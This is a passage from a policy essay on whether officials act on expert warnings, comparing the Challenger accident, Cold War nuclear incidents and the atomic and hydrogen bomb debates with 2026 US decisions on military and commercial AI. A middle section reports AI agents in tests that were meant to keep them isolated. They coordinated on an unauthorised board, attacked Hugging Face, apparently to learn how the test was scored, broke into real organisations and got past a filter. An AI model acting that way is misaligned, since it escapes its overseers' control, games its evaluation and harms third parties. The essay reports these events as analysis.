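By then, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. Under the rule of thumb used for the drones, that record supported 95 per cent confidence only in a loss rate below about 12 per cent. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011.

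Nuclear forces also could have learned more from the warnings they had. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes a night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

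Sagan argued that military organisations learned too little from such incidents. Commanders had reasons to keep them quiet, to blame the operators, or to treat a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked. If he is right, senior officials may discount a danger because their subordinates have hidden or explained away the evidence.

Both books concern organisations that already had a record of trouble, and Vaughan picked her case because it ended in disaster. Organisations tolerate many oddities that turn out to be harmless, so an official who has got used to a warning isn't necessarily wrong. There has also been no accidental nuclear war, which is some evidence that the safeguards worked, though luck could also explain it. Patriot's success in 1991 made the Army complacent about the system's automatic mode, which fits normalisation well. Normalisation is a poor explanation for Hegseth's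 memorandum, because he ranked the risks before the department had much experience with the systems he wanted.

### Too few people who can check

Officials who can't judge a technical warning themselves need someone in government who can. In the United States, that job falls largely to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests new AI models. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its funding would be nearly $60 million a year based on FedScoop's figure, or nearly $90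 million based on IFP's.

A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the agency needs closer to $100 million. The Pentagon wanted $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 550 times Obernolte's figure for a year of testing. Testing costs much less than buying weapons, and CAISI doesn't test weapons, but the gap is still very large. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more resources and told Congress that the experts it needs could easily earn more at private companies.

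The unit has also had an unsettled year. The White House removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Budd raised reports of this in a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By October the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official said this would bring them closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. In November the unit still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI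 safety* (2026).

More experts wouldn't necessarily have changed much. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they seem to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them. But the tests apparently had little effect on that decision, which came out of a contest between people close to the president. Officials who want evidence have to ask for it, and the priorities that NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, set for CAISI in March don't include loss of control. They are the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. British experts have more influence, and one advises the prime minister.

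A shortage of experts can also result from discounting the risk. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of new weapons to 46 people, about half its previous size. An official who thinks a danger is small will spend little on measuring it, so she will have little evidence that could change her mind.

### Distrust of developers

Officials lack experts of their own and depend on developers for much of what they know about AI, but some think developers exaggerate. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of frightening governments into writing rules that would burden its competitors. Suspicion extends to former employees. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House removed Burns from CAISI after realising that he had worked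 for Anthropic.

Officials have some reason to suspect that developers' warnings are self-serving. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which attracts investors. Warnings can also lead to strict rules, which cost small competitors proportionally more than large ones. If developers would issue the same warnings whether or not they were true, officials would be right to ignore the warnings.

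Developers have at least as strong a reason to play down danger as to exaggerate it, because they want to sell. Their warnings that a product is unfit for some use therefore deserve less scepticism than their praise of it. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was more credible than a speech because it put revenue at risk, although a sceptic could answer that it also brought the company new customers. An official who distrusts the company can still have someone else test its claim.

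Officials have also ignored people with no commercial interest, which distrust of sellers can't explain. Hawley was an Army employee when he warned the Army about Patriot, and the Australian lawyers who doubted income averaging worked for the government.

### Could the officials be right?

None of this shows that officials are wrong. An official who hurries because she fears blame can still be right to hurry, just as a researcher who worries about AI partly because it brings her grants may be right to worry.

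Officials have better reasons for their judgement than many critics admit. Experts disagree widely about loss of control, and most of the evidence comes from experiments and arguments, not from disasters. A month after Hegseth's memorandum, Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems couldn't cause loss of control, and the later evidence review called it only "weakly plausible". Waiting can also do harm. If Ukraine had held back its guidance software until someone could prove it safe, it would have lost more soldiers for the same number of hits. Officials may also know things about rivals that outsiders don't.

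This defence is strongest for the models that existed when Hegseth wrote. But he also ordered the department to adopt future models within a month of their release, and neither he nor the experts could know what those models would be able to do.

An experiment could help separate bias from sound judgement. A rival's progress can be a good reason to accept more risk from one's own AI, but it doesn't make a given system less likely to fail. Researchers could show officials identical test results for one system, telling half of them that China has just fielded something similar and the other half that China is years behind. They would ask everyone how likely it is that operators will be unable to stop the system within a year, and what likelihood they would accept. Officials with sound judgement might accept a higher likelihood when told that China has a similar system, but their estimates should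 match those of the other group. If their estimates are lower, they are persuading themselves that a risk they want to take is small. Lushenko's experiments with officers can't show this, because he asked how much they trusted a technology, and trust depends on both how likely they think failure is and how much risk they will accept.

The Pentagon's decisions could provide a similar test. If the Barrier Removal Board waives requirements as readily for systems that did badly in early trials as for those that did well, it isn't weighing risk. Before a system enters service, the department could also write down the error rate at which it will withdraw the system. Raising that limit after the system has exceeded it, with no new evidence that the errors matter less, would repeat what NASA did with the shuttle's seals. Outsiders can't yet check the waivers or the error limits, but the armed services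 committees in Congress could ask for the records.

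## Do expert warnings and incidents change officials' decisions?

Warnings and incidents changed what American officials asked of AI companies in 2026, but had much less effect on what officials let AI do for the government. Decades earlier, scientists who had worked on nuclear weapons asked the government to hold back from using the atomic bomb in 1945 and from developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but it went ahead both times.

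### The atomic bomb, 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on the atomic bomb, concluded that the military should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton briefed staff at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory the next day, which set off "a flurry of activity", according to *The Manhattan Project*. Seven scientists there, led by James Franck, finished a reply on 11 June.

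*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the secret of the atomic bomb couldn't last, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years later.) The report considered an early surprise attack on Japan unwise whether or not nations could agree to control the weapon. If they could, the attack would make America hard to trust when it proposed the agreement. If they couldn't, an arms race would begin the morning after the first explosion, so America should delay that explosion while it built up its lead. If agreement was possible, the report recommended demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before representatives of other nations.

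Franck took the document to Washington the next day. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him falsely that Stimson was out of town, so Franck gave it to an assistant. Compton added a covering note complaining that Franck's group had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He also thought that unless the bomb was used, the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the document.

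The government did ask four senior scientists for advice: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported on 16 June that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another. The four could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. An official could therefore truthfully say that he had consulted the experts and followed their advice.

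The physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues made a milder request on 17 July, the day after the first nuclear test. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes how the petition passed through Compton and another official to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and disliked Szilard. Groves didn't send it on to Stimson until August. An aide filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman read it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

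The Allies had published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, and Japan had not accepted them. Part of what Szilard wanted had therefore happened, but not because of his petition. Judging a warning's influence by whether a government later did what it asked for can mean crediting the warning with something it didn't cause, and this applies to the events of 2026 too.

Few of the signers went on working on weapons after the war. Some couldn't get security clearance, while others still objected to the work.

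### The hydrogen bomb, 1949

The Soviet atomic test in 1949 led several scientists and a powerful senator to press for a far larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to develop the Super as a high priority. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and Fermi was a member. Both had supported the military use of the atomic bomb four years earlier, so they were hard to dismiss as pacifists.

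None of the eight members present at the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse the proposal to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, and saw no limit to its power except what a plane or ship could carry. Six members thought America should never build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted America to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. The committee also urged the government to make more atomic weapons for the battlefield and to study how to produce more material for bombs.

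This time the warning reached the president. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) gave Truman the views of the advisers and of the five commissioners, who opposed going ahead at that time by three to two. Henry Smyth, one of the three, pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, one of the other two, feared that holding back could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. He wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and build the bomb if that failed.

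According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, military leaders replied that the scientists had no business suggesting strategy and that the Soviets would certainly pursue the weapon. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* judges that he had little real doubt about his decision. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work on all forms of atomic weapon would continue, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

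On paper, Truman had ordered less than a crash programme. In a letter that day (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman*), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. But the advisers had already explained that nobody could find that out without building one and setting it off. A document quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions". A defence ministry that tries out an AI system in live operations faces the same difficulty, because by the end of the trial it has trained its crews and written its plans around the system.

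America tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that the advisers had been basically right (York, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's circle would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness. If Sakharov was right, an American pledge wouldn't have stopped the Soviet programme, though America might still have been safe with its large stock of atomic bombs. Truman had to decide without knowing how soon the Soviets would test such a weapon, how they would respond to American restraint, or whether atomic bombs would be enough to keep America safe.

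### Where the likeness to AI companies breaks down

The scientists of 1945 could only argue, because the government employed them and owned the bombs. An AI company owns its model and can refuse to sell it or to train the next one. It can also go to court and to the newspapers, as Anthropic did, whereas wartime secrecy laws stopped Franck and Szilard from taking their objections to the public. But officials have more reason to suspect a company's motives than they had to suspect Szilard's, because a company has sales to protect.

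The 1945 dispute was also different because it was about diplomacy and morals. Hardly anyone on either side doubted that the bomb would work. The answer that scientists should leave strategy to others had some force then. Teller, another physicist, later recalled that Oppenheimer had used it to talk him out of circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos, saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics. That answer has less force against Dario Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons, which is largely a technical judgment that his product isn't reliable enough for them.

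The two nuclear cases are also famous partly because the government rejected the advice, but it has accepted other warnings. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe, after members of Congress and a weapons scientist had found them poorly guarded. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, after scientists had argued that they were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The locks gave Kennedy more control over his own forces, and Nixon lost little by giving up biological weapons. Szilard and Oppenheimer, by contrast, had asked Truman to give up something he thought might win a war or deter one.

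Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that officials in 2026 will find it easiest to accept a warning about AI when acting on it strengthens their own control or limits someone else.

### Claude Mythos and the order of June

In January 2025 President Trump told officials to end President Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI, and his action plan that July called for dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a change of direction in June 2026. Klare attributes it to a combination of evidence that models were getting around their makers' restrictions, the dispute with Anthropic, and a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos.

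Anthropic had revealed that Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing code that an attacker could use to break into sensitive systems. The company and the administration at first tried to restrict access to the model. Experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar abilities or were close to having them, so keeping one model from the public wouldn't protect anyone for long.

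On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI security. As Klare explains it, the arrangement works like this:

1. The National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, decides when a system is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can volunteer the model for an independent government review before releasing it.
3. The developer repairs any flaws that the reviewers find.

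The order also calls for a clearinghouse in which government and industry find and fix weaknesses in important software together.

Here a developer's warning probably did affect policy, since the order deals with the danger that Anthropic had described. The warning was also easy to act on. Officials could check whether the flaws were real, and their own networks could be attacked. Nobody had to give up a weapon, and although cooperating with the review took developers some time, they could decline.

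Klare counts NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, as part of the same cautious turn because it requires rigorous testing. The memorandum also bans using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of Americans, but such surveillance was already forbidden, and Trump told agencies in the same document to adopt AI faster.

### The incidents of the summer

Between 11 and 13 July somebody broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July OpenAI found that a group of its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were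 mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The break-in wouldn't count as loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' strict definition, because OpenAI regained control, but it would under the EU's broader one. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

The developers responded first. OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks in August, and in late September it paused work with its most capable models after an agent in training got past a filter and reached an outside chatbot. It also shelved the public release of a new model, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. There is no public sign that any government ordered these pauses.

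Officials' responses are harder to connect to the incidents. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI developers. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have caused it.

The White House accord of 29 September is more likely to be a case of expert warnings changing a decision. In mid-September Trump was still dismissing guardrails on AI. Two weeks later he and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei had called on 12 September for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, so the government may have borrowed the idea from a developer. The accord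 is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

On 25 September the United States had also announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI. Rivals who warn each other about accidents are less likely to mistake one for an attack. Biden and Xi had affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government promised to keep any other decision under human control.

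On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The group was to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's remit, quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, requires him to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Those threats could include a military system that stops obeying orders, but the wording doesn't require him to consider one.

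The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force, which targets foreign states, international criminals and people committing fraud (Engadget, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). These are all groups that might misuse AI, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had attacked without anyone telling them to.

### The change in Congress

By 12 November, Democrats had won at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Greenberg Traurig. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains that they still can't write AI policy alone, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. On those figures, Democrats need five Republican senators to pass a bill, and 12 Republican senators and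 35 House Republicans to override a Trump veto.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a strong law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks a defeated Republican party will be more willing to defy Trump, and that Trump may sign because AI companies are softening their opposition. The prediction about Republicans is plausible, since only a few more votes are needed in the Senate. Whether Trump would sign is a guess, as Hashim more or less admits. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, warning that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

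Nearly all these proposals are about companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Senior House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. WilmerHale also expects bills that would require a "kill switch" (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

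From January, Democrats will control hearings and subpoenas, which they can use to question the government about its own use of AI. WilmerHale expects them to examine how the Pentagon uses AI in military planning and "what limits govern the use". Hearings can't impose rules on a department, though embarrassment can lead it to write its own.

Congress can also attach conditions to funding, though so far it has mostly offered more money. The Senate's defence spending bill, drafted under the Republican majority, would add $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology. The senators wrote this during or after a summer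 of AI incidents, but they were still worried mainly that the military was too slow.

### Which limits grew?

The table groups the main official responses by whom they restrain. It includes measures that began before the summer because they show what officials were already willing to do.

| Official response | Limits on what companies build or release | Limits on what government may delegate to AI |
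|---|---|---|
| Handling of Claude Mythos, spring 2026 | Officials tried to restrict access | None |
| Executive order, 2 June | Review before release, if the developer volunteers | None reported |
| NSPM-11, June | Suppliers must not be able to disable or secretly change systems in use | Testing and controllability, with no role ruled out |
| US–China dialogue, 25 September | None yet | None yet |
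| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls and an outside auditor, both voluntary | None |
| Trade commission inquiry, confirmed 30 September | None yet | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | None yet | None yet |
| House Democrats' request | Incident reports within 48 hours, if companies agree | None |
| 2027 defence bill, unfinished | Little | Rules on autonomous weapons in the Senate version, a record of AI incidents in the House version |
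| Geneva talks, 21 November | None | A text due within two years, possibly not binding |

Caution grew mainly in the first column, but it was not very strong there. The executive order, the accord and the request for incident reports all depend on companies' consent. NSPM-11's limit on suppliers is firmer, but it protects the military's access to AI and has little to do with AI's dangers. In the second column, only NSPM-11 was in force by early December.

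Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command one day after Trump signed the accord, so the summer's events don't seem to have made the Pentagon more hesitant about autonomy.

Self-interest would explain this pattern, since officials prefer rules that bind other people. The location of the accidents would also explain it, since they happened at companies and during companies' tests. No one has publicly reported a comparable failure in 2026 of an AI system that a government had put in a control role. An official who tightened the rules for developers after the Hugging Face incident but left the Pentagon's rules unchanged may have been responding to the evidence she had.

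When their own systems cause an accident, governments do restrict how they use them, but often by adding a step for the operator rather than by ending automated control of the task. American commanders did this after the first accidental Patriot shooting.

### Rules made in secret, or later

A defence official might answer that the second column looks empty because outsiders can't see what is in it. Rules on when a weapon may fire would help an enemy, so governments have good reason to keep them secret. NSPM-11's classified annex and an unpublished revision of the directive on autonomous weapons may contain some. Kennedy's order to lock up nuclear weapons was also secret, so someone who judged his government's caution by its public statements in 1962 would have missed one of the most useful safety measures of the Cold War.

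Secret rules can be looser than public ones. Eisenhower's advance authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons stayed secret for decades, and the public would probably have found it alarming. Without other evidence, outsiders who know a policy has a classified annex should be less certain about the government's limits, and no more confident that they are strict.

The claim that rules come later is easier to accept, because governments usually regulate a technology after they have used it for a while. Locks on nuclear weapons arrived 17 years after the first atomic bomb. AI is changing faster, and a late rule has to displace habits and contracts formed in the meantime. The delay also helps companies less than the government, since officials produced an order and an accord for developers within months.

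Even secret rules leave some evidence outside the department that sets them. If a department forbade AI to choose human targets, it would have to tell its suppliers, and it would request a way to enforce the ban in its purchase documents. The defense secretary must also tell Congress about any change to the autonomous weapons directive. The new chairs of the armed services committees could ask about changes in a closed session in January, then tell the public whether the limits had tightened since the summer without revealing what they were.
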